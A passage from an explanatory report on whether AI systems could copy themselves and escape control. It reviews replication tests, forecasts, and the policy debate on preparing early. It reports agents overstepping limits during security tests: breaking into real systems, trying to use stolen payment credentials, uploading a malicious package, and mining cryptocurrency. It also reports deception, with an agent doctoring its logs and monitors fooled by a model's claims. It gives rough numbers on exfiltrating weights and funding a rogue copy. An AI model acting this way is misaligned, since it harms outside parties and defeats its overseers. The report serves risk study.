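The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds the termination test. Its summary of changes reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "Operation Recovery rate" rose from 0% to 70% under threat. But that model had completed the load task in every trial, and the 0% appears to be its rate of making too many copies. The edition tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 elsewhere, but its replication results cover only models from May 2025 or earlier. All the copies stayed on a cluster the researchers controlled, and the closed models copied only their harness. These tests are therefore fairly good evidence that agents will copy themselves unasked when it helps with their work, but very little evidence that they would try to escape their operators.

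### Looking for unprompted attempts

By the end of 2025, the UK's AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems without seeing one try to replicate spontaneously. This is evidence against frequent attempts, since two years of testing would probably have revealed a model that regularly tried to copy itself.

Testing could miss rare attempts. The search that AISI describes in most detail covered about 2,700 test transcripts, and it looked for deliberate underperformance rather than copying. Suppose someone had searched the same number of transcripts for copying attempts and found none. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 900 (3/2,700). At that rate, a model run a million times a day in similar situations would make more than 1,000 attempts a day. Most would presumably fail, but one success would be enough to start a rogue population.

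Many tests also give the model no opportunity to copy itself unprompted. In most capability tests, the model is told to replicate, and in tests unrelated to replication, it may have no reason to copy itself and nowhere to put a copy. More recent evidence comes from a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents had hours of freedom, real internet access and a hard problem to solve.

### The incidents of 2026

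In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute each discovered or disclosed that models had attacked real outside systems during security tests. The main accounts are Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a later assessment by Anthropic (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Tests run by | What the models had to do | How they reached the internet | What they did there |
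|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve a hacking benchmark | Exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Broke into a system that held information about the benchmark |
| Anthropic and a partner | Find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target | A set-up error left the connection open | Broke into the systems of real organisations |
| AISI | Find protected data in a simulated network | The testers allowed it, so that agents could download tools | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project |

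In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against lumping these cases together. Only OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

None of these accounts describes a model copying itself. Anthropic found that each of its runs involved a single instance working alone, and saw no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. Axios similarly concludes that OpenAI's agents stayed focused on their tests. AISI's report doesn't expressly rule out copying, but it lists fake identities, malicious code and deceptive messages among the agents' actions, so it would probably have included self-replication if that had happened.

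Two incidents could easily be mistaken for a model copying itself without being told to. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real computers installed it. This spread a small program that the model had written, not the model itself. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts that they could reuse. Later agents found and used the accounts, so the first agent still had influence after its run ended, although it had not copied itself.

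The incidents still provide some support for Omohundro. In Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to acquire money, and the exercise was about finding a piece of data. This is a chain of instrumental goals like the ones Omohundro described. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and considered adopting a new identity to continue. AISI attributes the deception to persistence with a hard task, and in some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also acted deceptively in some runs where they had everything they needed.

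Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The conditions were unusual, since the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and given the models hacking tasks. A model doing ordinary office work would probably behave much better.

The record contains less evidence of self-preservation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, which suggests it wasn't trying to preserve itself. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

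These models might still copy themselves in other circumstances. Here, copying would have done little for them. Nobody was threatening to shut them down, a second copy wouldn't obviously have solved the exercise, and their weights were on company servers they couldn't easily reach. In the inequality above, p and q were about equal. Models that will create fake people and take credentials to finish an exercise might well copy themselves if that were the easiest way to finish it, and copying would be much easier for an open-weight model.

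Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for similar events. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. An attempt by a model to copy itself onto an outside machine would surely have counted as serious, so the search is much stronger evidence than a few thousand test runs that such attempts are very rare, at least among Anthropic's models. However, Claude could have missed incidents. Monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too were convinced by the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

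It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really believed that, and AISI was also unsure when the agents in its tests understood that their actions were real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. LeCun's safeguards were supposed to work in this kind of situation, but they often failed in this model.

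In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably caused the drop. If so, LeCun is right that developers can influence how far a model will go for its task, but they have not yet made the safeguards reliable. Anthropic's tests before release had also not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, so a low rate of copying in today's tests is only limited evidence that the next model won't copy itself.

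## Forecasts of when such systems could arrive

Researchers have already demonstrated the parts of a worm that a person could launch against poorly protected GPU servers, so that threat hardly needs a forecast. It is harder to predict when such a worm could run on household devices, when a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could keep itself running outside the company that built it, and when superintelligence might arrive.

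### Small models on household devices

Zhou and Freeman expect a small open-weight model (30 billion parameters or fewer) to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 is the large model that had spread a smaller one across their test network. Zhou and Freeman call the forecast a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index.

Zhou and Freeman expect a small model this year that can match GLM-5.2 in a simplified test, and they think small replicators may be possible soon after that. News coverage can make this projection sound broader than it is. For example, the subheading of Stanciuc's *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (2026) states that self-spreading AI could arrive this year.

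Even matching GLM-5.2 would be a big jump. It has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times the limit for a small model, and it became the leading open-weight model only in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). A small model would have to catch up in about six months. That is fast, but the date is plausible because there is some precedent and because training can improve a model without making it larger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and GLM-5.2 was somewhat behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 is also the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but scored 16 points higher on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, a large part of setting up a copy.

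As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the whole cycle. This is weak evidence against the projection, since its deadline was still a few weeks away and very few groups run such tests. A more visible warning sign would be a small model that matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of reasoning, coding and work as an agent. Such a model might still be unable to complete the cycle, because an average over many tests can hide small models' weakness at doing all the steps in order.

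Speed is a further problem. GLM-5.2 uses about 43,000 output tokens per task on the index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so some of its improvement may come from reasoning at greater length. The extra tokens make little difference on a data-centre GPU, but at the 0.39 tokens a second that Zhou and Freeman measured on their 15 TV boxes, they would lengthen a task from about 19 hours to about 31. If small models catch up by reasoning for longer, they could pass the test on a fast computer and still be very slow on the devices they are meant to infect. Stanciuc reports that the researchers expect each copy to take a day or more.

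A trend on simplified tasks may also not carry over to real networks, because the tasks leave out the hardest steps. Suppose a worm gets into 5% of the devices it tries and can set itself up on 40% of those (both figures are invented). It then succeeds on 2% of the devices it tries. If better models raise the second figure to 80%, it still succeeds on only 4%. Zhou and Freeman's test can't measure progress on breaking in, because its targets required no login.

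No one in the test was trying to stop the worm, either. On a real network, it would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect this. They would have time to do so if the worm needed a day or more per copy.

These are good reasons to expect the real capability to arrive later than the test result, but perhaps not much later. Ordinary malware such as Kimwolf can already take over household devices, so someone launching an AI worm could use a conventional program to break in and leave only the setup to the model. The missing break-in step therefore weakens the case for a small model that spreads on its own initiative more than the case for one that somebody launches.

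The software executive Gregory Kurtzer told people to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities", in a post that Nolan quotes. This is fair advice about headlines, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the projection, because any forecast is about something not yet demonstrated. It would be more useful to know how well the same trend predicted earlier small models.

### Frontier models outside their companies

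Forecasts with dates are scarcer for rogue frontier models. METR's judgement that rogue replication was very unlikely covered only the six months to May 2026. Researchers more often name the obstacles, chiefly getting the weights out, finding enough hardware and paying for it.

In AISI's 2025 tests, getting a closed model's weights out past realistic defences was still difficult. The size of the files alone is not much protection. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up roughly five terabytes. Sending that would take more than four and a half days over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, but only a little over an hour over a 10-gigabit connection, which is common in data centres.

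Better hacking skills could weaken this obstacle. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. A model that good might find a way through its own company's defences. But the company can use the same model to look for flaws in those defences first, and it is unclear which side gains more.

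Open-weight models have made the difficulty of escape matter less, because their weights are already public. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. If the gap stays this small, a rogue model could have roughly the ability of a recent frontier model without anyone stealing its weights. Defenders would still have access to newer and better models.

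Hardware is a bigger constraint for larger models. The table shows how many GPUs are needed just to hold the weights. It assumes one byte per parameter, 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, and a rental price of $1 to $2 per GPU per hour, the range that Air and colleagues give for their smaller models.

| Model | Size of weights | GPUs needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 1 | $9,000 to $18,000 |
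| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 744 gigabytes | 10 | $88,000 to $175,000 |
| A closed model with 5 trillion | 5,000 gigabytes | 63 | $550,000 to $1.1 million |

The real costs are probably higher, because a running model needs memory for more than its weights. Air and colleagues' estimate for their 122-billion-parameter model is about twice what this method would give. Compressing the weights can reduce the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

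Even millions of hijacked household devices would provide too little computing power to run a frontier model. Nolan notes that these models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. A stolen copy would run in someone else's data centre, whose owner could also shut it down.

Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle for any fixed level of ability, because smaller models keep matching older, larger ones. The newest models may still need as much hardware as ever, so a rogue population would probably consist of models somewhat less capable than the newest ones.

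Paying for the hardware looks easier than it did in 2023, when the agents METR tested could barely finish a scam email. GLM-5.2 scores 1524 on GDPval-AA, where 1000 is the human baseline. By the usual formula for such ratings, the AI models used as judges would prefer its work to the human work about 95% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−524/400)) ≈ 0.95). A paying client may judge differently, but an agent could probably sell work of this quality. The same GPUs can also run many agents at once, so the agents could share the rent.

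A rogue model would still have to find clients and receive their money, and every model in AISI's 2025 tests failed the identity check. A rogue copy of GLM-5.2 would also compete with the model's maker, which offers it to anyone for about 46 cents per task on the index, so selling the same work openly would bring a thin margin at best. The copy might earn more by posing as a human freelancer or by stealing.

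An AI that stole computing power would not need clients. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is only one case, and the agent was not supporting copies of itself, but it did turn computing power into money without being asked.

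Installing a copy has improved most visibly of the skills needed, as Air and colleagues' tests of the three Claude models showed. Progress on persistence, a weak point in AISI's 2025 tests, is harder to judge. A rogue population would have to keep its machines for months while people tried to remove it.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, offers a rough guide. Anthropic reports that it has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. At that rate, models would reach a month of skilled work (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027. But nobody works against the model in these tasks, and METR already has trouble measuring the newest models. Still, the trend makes a rogue open-weight model a realistic concern for the next few years, if one has the propensity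 to go rogue. A rogue copy of the best closed model would probably take longer, because it would also need stolen weights and dozens of unmonitored GPUs.

### AI that speeds up AI development

The case for superintelligence arriving soon depends heavily on AI improving AI. *When AI builds itself* discusses the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

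Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also too high.

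The largest gain comes from a narrow task, in which Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small model. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Other measures cover different things, but the gains are smaller in those that come closer to research as a whole.

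Claude can also carry out some research projects. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

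People are still better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

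This limits how much AI can speed up the whole process, by a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole process speeds up only 3.6 times. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would be only 5 times faster. If only 5% of the work still needed people, the maximum speedup would be 20 times. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

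Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall if judgement turns out to need a new idea or if chips and electricity run short. AI could do most of the work while people still set the direction, or AI systems could build their successors entirely by themselves. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second future, but it gives no date for the third. Anthropic sells the models in question, and Claude judged some of the results, so the evidence may be somewhat biased. It is still strong enough to conclude that AI is already speeding up AI development, but not to determine by how much.

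None of this involves replication. If the result were a superintelligence, it could almost certainly copy itself out of the company's data centre, but that doesn't mean it would try.

### How far apart the experts are

People at frontier AI companies disagree widely about timing. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, many staff expect AI to automate their jobs soon, and some thought the end of 2026 was plausible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that by September 2026 there would be AI "research interns" that meaningfully speed up human researchers, a much lower bar than automating them.

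Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening, but an article from the company said a few months later that it had not yet been reached. Hubinger was counting any use of AI to build better AI, while the article meant a system that needs no people.

In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His forecast doesn't specify that the AI systems would replicate or be superintelligent, and it describes the risk as high without giving a numerical probability.

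*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a panel's estimates for a different milestone, the point at which AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

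That milestone is easier to reach than superintelligence in one respect, because a system only has to beat a very good professional, not far exceed the best. It is harder in another, because the system has to do this in every occupation the milestone covers, so the date depends on the last one in which it succeeds. A system could be far better than any human at hacking and AI research years before it is better than nearly all lawyers, teachers and therapists. For escape and replication, hacking skill matters much more than teaching skill. The panel also answered in April and May, before the models of the second half of 2026 came out.

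Christiano's warning and the panel's dates are therefore less contradictory than they look. Someone could give 2047 as the median date for the panel's milestone and still see a 10% chance of a takeover by 2029, which many people would consider high for such an event. But the two forecasts suggest very different levels of urgency, and nobody has a track record of predicting anything like superintelligence.

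Other researchers doubt that superintelligence is close. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because predicting text doesn't teach them enough about how the physical world works. He expects machines to get there eventually with a different design. His doubt is reasonable for general intelligence, but it is less reassuring about hacking or AI research, which involve mostly text and code.

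In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether superintelligence is a useful idea. They argue that people's power comes largely from their tools and institutions, which AI will also strengthen. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a sudden economic transformation, but it is a weaker argument about a system that spreads by breaking into computers, since no organisation has to adopt it.

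In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue mathematically that producing human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing power required grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. Critics reply that the proof allows for any pattern of data, while real human behaviour has structure that a learning system can exploit. Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to human-like intelligence, and a system could be dangerous without being human-like.

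These forecasts are, at most, about when superintelligence will arrive. The arrival of a self-replicating one would also depend on whether it tries to copy itself and whether anyone can stop it, which none of the forecasts covers.

The forecasts for the three threats differ by decades. A skilled attacker could plausibly build an AI worm for GPU servers now, and one for household devices might become possible in 2027. A rogue open-weight model could be capable of surviving within a few years, but nobody knows whether one would try. Serious estimates for superintelligence range from a few years to the middle of the century, and some researchers expect it will never arrive. The earliest date is for the threat most like past computer worms, so it can't be used as a forecast for the most catastrophic threat.

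## Why prepare before the capability arrives, and the case against

Estimated dates for the different threats run from this year to never, so nobody can plan to finish the safeguards just in time. People who want to act first reason that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made this argument in the journal *Science*, after an earlier version circulated in October 2023. The 25 researchers warned that autonomous AI systems might copy themselves across server networks, as computer worms do, to avoid human intervention. They thought society was already behind schedule in preparing.

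### The reasons for haste

Some mistakes are permanent. Six years of clean-up did not clear Conficker from the internet, and nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops casual users, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The company behind a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install the fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from released weights as irreversible and calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

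Developers therefore have to build safeguards into an open-weight model before they release it. The 2026 safety report cites a finding that removing harmful material from the training data protects a model against later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training. That result comes from work on biological threats, though. The skills needed for replication would probably be harder to remove, because many are ordinary system administration skills.

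Safeguards also take longer to build than models take to improve. The best models get noticeably better from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect that securing buildings and the hardware supply would take years.

The capability could also appear with little warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts no large jumps in AI progress as long as its inputs grow steadily. The ability to replicate could still improve suddenly, because it depends on completing a whole chain of steps, and the success rate for the chain can jump when the weakest step improves. This probably happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

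A better harness could have the same effect on a model that is already public. Guan and colleagues' worm relied heavily on its harness and used an unmodified model from 2025. The capability might therefore arrive as soon as somebody finishes a piece of software, with no new model for evaluators to test. Bengio and colleagues warned in *Science* that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so decisions that depend on its absence need large safety margins.

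### When preparation pays

A simple example makes the trade-off clearer. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that preparing now costs 1, and that self-replicating AI would cause a loss of 100 if it arrived and nobody had prepared. Suppose also that preparation would avert the whole loss. If p is the chance of arrival, preparing pays on average when

p × 100 > 1

so it pays at any chance above 1%. A sceptic who thought the chance was only 3% should still want to prepare.

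The result depends on the numbers. If preparation works only half the time, the chance of arrival has to be above 2% to justify preparing. If preparation costs 10 instead of 1, the chance has to be above 10%. Some proposals are expensive. One, in the *Science* article, is for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

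The comparison also leaves out the choice to wait for better information and prepare only if the capability is clearly arriving. Someone who waits saves the cost of preparing in every case where the threat never comes. But a late response may fail. If it costs 1 and works with probability r, the average cost of waiting is

p × (1 + 100 × (1 − r))

| Chance of arrival | Never prepare | Prepare now | Wait, if a late response works 95% of the time | Wait, if it works 50% of the time |
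|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.55 |
| 20% | 20 | 1 | 1.20 | 10.20 |

Better information is valuable only if it comes while people can still use it. If the capability has a 5% chance of arriving, waiting beats preparing now only if a late response works more than 81% of the time, and at a 20% chance that threshold rises to 96%.

Early preparation can also fail, because people may prepare for the wrong thing. If it works with probability e, acting now is the better choice when

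e − r > (1 − p)/(100p)

If the capability has a 5% chance of arriving, early preparation must be at least 19 percentage points more likely to work than a late response to be worthwhile. At 20%, a difference of 4 points is enough. Much of the dispute over acting first is about how likely each approach is to work, even when people argue about the chance of arrival.

These numbers differ between the three threats. For a worm on GPU servers, p is already high and there is little left to wait for. The loss might be modest, and a late response might work tolerably well, since defenders neutralised Conficker and WannaCry without removing every copy. For a self-replicating superintelligence, the loss would be enormous and a late response would probably fail. But nobody knows p, and there is much less reason to be confident that today's preparations would work.

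### What a late response would need

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion; shutting down the global internet; and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue system. The pulse and the shutdown would also hurt hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves, so a government would hesitate to use either until it was very sure of the threat.

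Less drastic measures also need preparation, because a government can't set them up quickly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists legal authority to order emergency shutdowns, networks that operators can quickly divide, and emergency control over who gets computing power. It also covers cases in which containment delays the worst outcome without stopping the rogue AI.

Governments would also have to work out what was attacking them. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need, because other countries' reactions would depend on it. In a real outbreak, copies would keep spreading while officials identified the source.

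Waiting for a clear warning also works only if people would act on one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an online essay, argues that they might not, because political groups increasingly believe different accounts of events. This concern is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for acting first, because a public that would ignore an actual incident is unlikely to support expensive measures against a hypothetical one.

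### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks emerges, so governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies the dilemma to state policy, quoting an earlier warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advance suddenly.

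For loss of control, the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put more weight on the danger of delay. If progress is extremely rapid and models often hide their real goals, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the necessary research. But the report also told policymakers to consider the costs of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises. The Google DeepMind researchers similarly think that severe harms need to be addressed before the evidence is conclusive, although early measures are more likely to backfire. They accept deferring work on an individual risk until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. In the example, deferring makes sense when r will still be high by then.

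Weak evidence of a risk can also mean the tests are weak. Uuk and colleagues attribute their own verdict on loss of control to immature testing, not to a finding that the risk is low. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 safety report, which covers research published before December 2025, found a large gap between limited laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. By the following October, researchers had watched a model break into one server after another and copy its weights to each. Persistence against active defenders remains largely untested, but a government relying on the report's summary would have missed much of the progress towards it.

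### Rules written too early

The most serious objection to early rules is that nobody knows enough to target them well. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem half a century ago. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* explains that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but too little is known about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and costly. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes this dilemma worse because it develops fast, is opaque and spreads across many industries.

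Early rules sometimes miss their target. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. More recently, some AI rules have applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power during inference.

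Experts aren't optimistic about most legal measures either. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 specialists judged 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical each round. The panel was small and entirely American, but if it was right, e could be low for many kinds of regulation.

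Winter and Bullock respond that governments can prepare to regulate without regulating heavily yet. They want governments to hire experts, gather information from companies and create flexible legal powers, and to spend almost unlimited public money doing so. Hiring scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years, so they think the work has to start before the need is clear. In the worked example, suppose that spending 0.2 now raises a late response's chance of working from 50% to 90%. If the capability has a 5% chance of arriving, the average cost is then 0.75, compared with 1 for preparing fully now and 2.55 for waiting.

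This is a good answer for threats that give some warning and can still be stopped. It is weaker for open-weight models, which no government can recall. It also depends on governments using their new powers in time.

Some preparations don't need a precise forecast. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that many different threats call for the same measures, such as strong security for model weights. Patching and monitoring GPU servers also help against human attackers, even if no AI worm ever appears. Collingridge's objection is therefore much stronger against detailed rules about AI systems than against measures like these.

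### False alarms

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, who compares the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", and responds that a single technical breakthrough could leave far less time to prepare than people expect. But at least one past alarm about AI looks excessive. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

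Reassurances can also be wrong. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published by the American think tank Brookings, argued that there was plenty of time. It supported this by claiming that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at a human technician's level. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had beaten two human researchers on an open research problem.

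The stronger part of the Brookings argument is that researchers and governments have limited resources and should mostly spend them on more urgent harms. Preparing does take resources from that work, and any decision to prepare should account for this. Bengio and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in *Science* that present and future risks often share causes and solutions, so the same work can help with both. For replication, this is true of better computer security but less true of plans for confronting a superintelligence.

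*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how demands for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. There was already considerable evidence of harm in both cases, so the comparison is fairer for AI worms, which researchers have built in the laboratory, than for a self-replicating superintelligence. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence, which is useful whichever side is right.

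Past false alarms should lower p, but they don't rule out a real threat. If 19 out of 20 similar alarms proved false, the chance that the next was genuine would be 5%, still well above the 1% in the example. However, the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost any imagined threat if the supposed loss were large enough. Winter and Bullock object to an extreme version of it, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. They point out that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions could forfeit this benefit. Spending much on a threat should require at least some evidence that it is physically and technically possible, and such evidence clearly exists for AI worms.

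### Open models and large companies

Early rules could also seriously harm open-weight models. These models let small companies and poorer countries build on systems they couldn't afford to train, adapt them to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Safety researchers also rely on them, including for much of the experimental work on self-replication.

The usual reply is to regulate only the most powerful systems. That may be a good approach to superintelligence, but it would miss the worms, which can use models small enough for a single GPU. The *Science* article, for example, proposes the closest scrutiny for the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and would exempt small, predictable ones. Rules that covered the models worms can use would burden the researchers and small companies that this exemption protects.

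Regulators could look at marginal risk instead of size, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models already available. If an equally capable model is already public, blocking another achieves little. But Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 safety report that small increases can add up over many releases. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate before anyone has used the model, though it is still probably a better test than size.

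A related worry is that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that the heads of the three leading American AI companies all published governance plans in June and July 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, modelled on aviation regulation, for every model above a threshold of computing power. This threshold would exempt most small developers at first. But a rival trying to catch up would have to pay for the tests just as it began to compete, and the largest companies can afford them most easily.

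Companies may also gain from the alarm. Anthropic, which sells AI, is one source of the warning that AI could soon spread by itself, and that warning implies that the technology is powerful. This is a good reason to check the company's claims. But companies can also profit from delaying precautions, since a developer that postpones a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Commentators can have ties to the industry too. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, but states that the article's views are its authors' own.

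None of these interests makes an argument wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 recommends giving particular weight to independent evaluators, because economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect. Much of the best evidence on replication comes from outside the companies, including the experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues. Discounting all of Anthropic's evidence would remove most of what is known about TV boxes but very little of what is known about worms on GPU servers.

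### Ordinary security and risky research

The view that ordinary security is enough is a strong objection to special rules for AI worms but a much weaker one to preparing. Installing patches and requiring passwords are themselves preparation, and many owners still neglect them.

Ordinary security is less likely to be enough for the companies that hold the most capable models. According to the 2026 safety report, AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. To stop a foreign intelligence service or its own model from taking the weights, a company would need much stronger protection than most businesses have.

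Research on the threat can also help people who want to cause harm. The risk depends on what researchers publish. A table of success rates shows defenders how urgent the problem is and gives attackers little practical help, but a working harness could supply much of a worm's ability. Researchers can make the experiments safer by running them on isolated networks, much as the Carnegie Endowment suggests using harmless substitutes to test AI help with biological weapons.

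Even careful publication shows attackers that the idea works. But other developers are likely to find this out as models improve, and defenders who stop testing would have no warning. Publishing the results and withholding the working tools therefore seems a sensible compromise.

### If-then commitments

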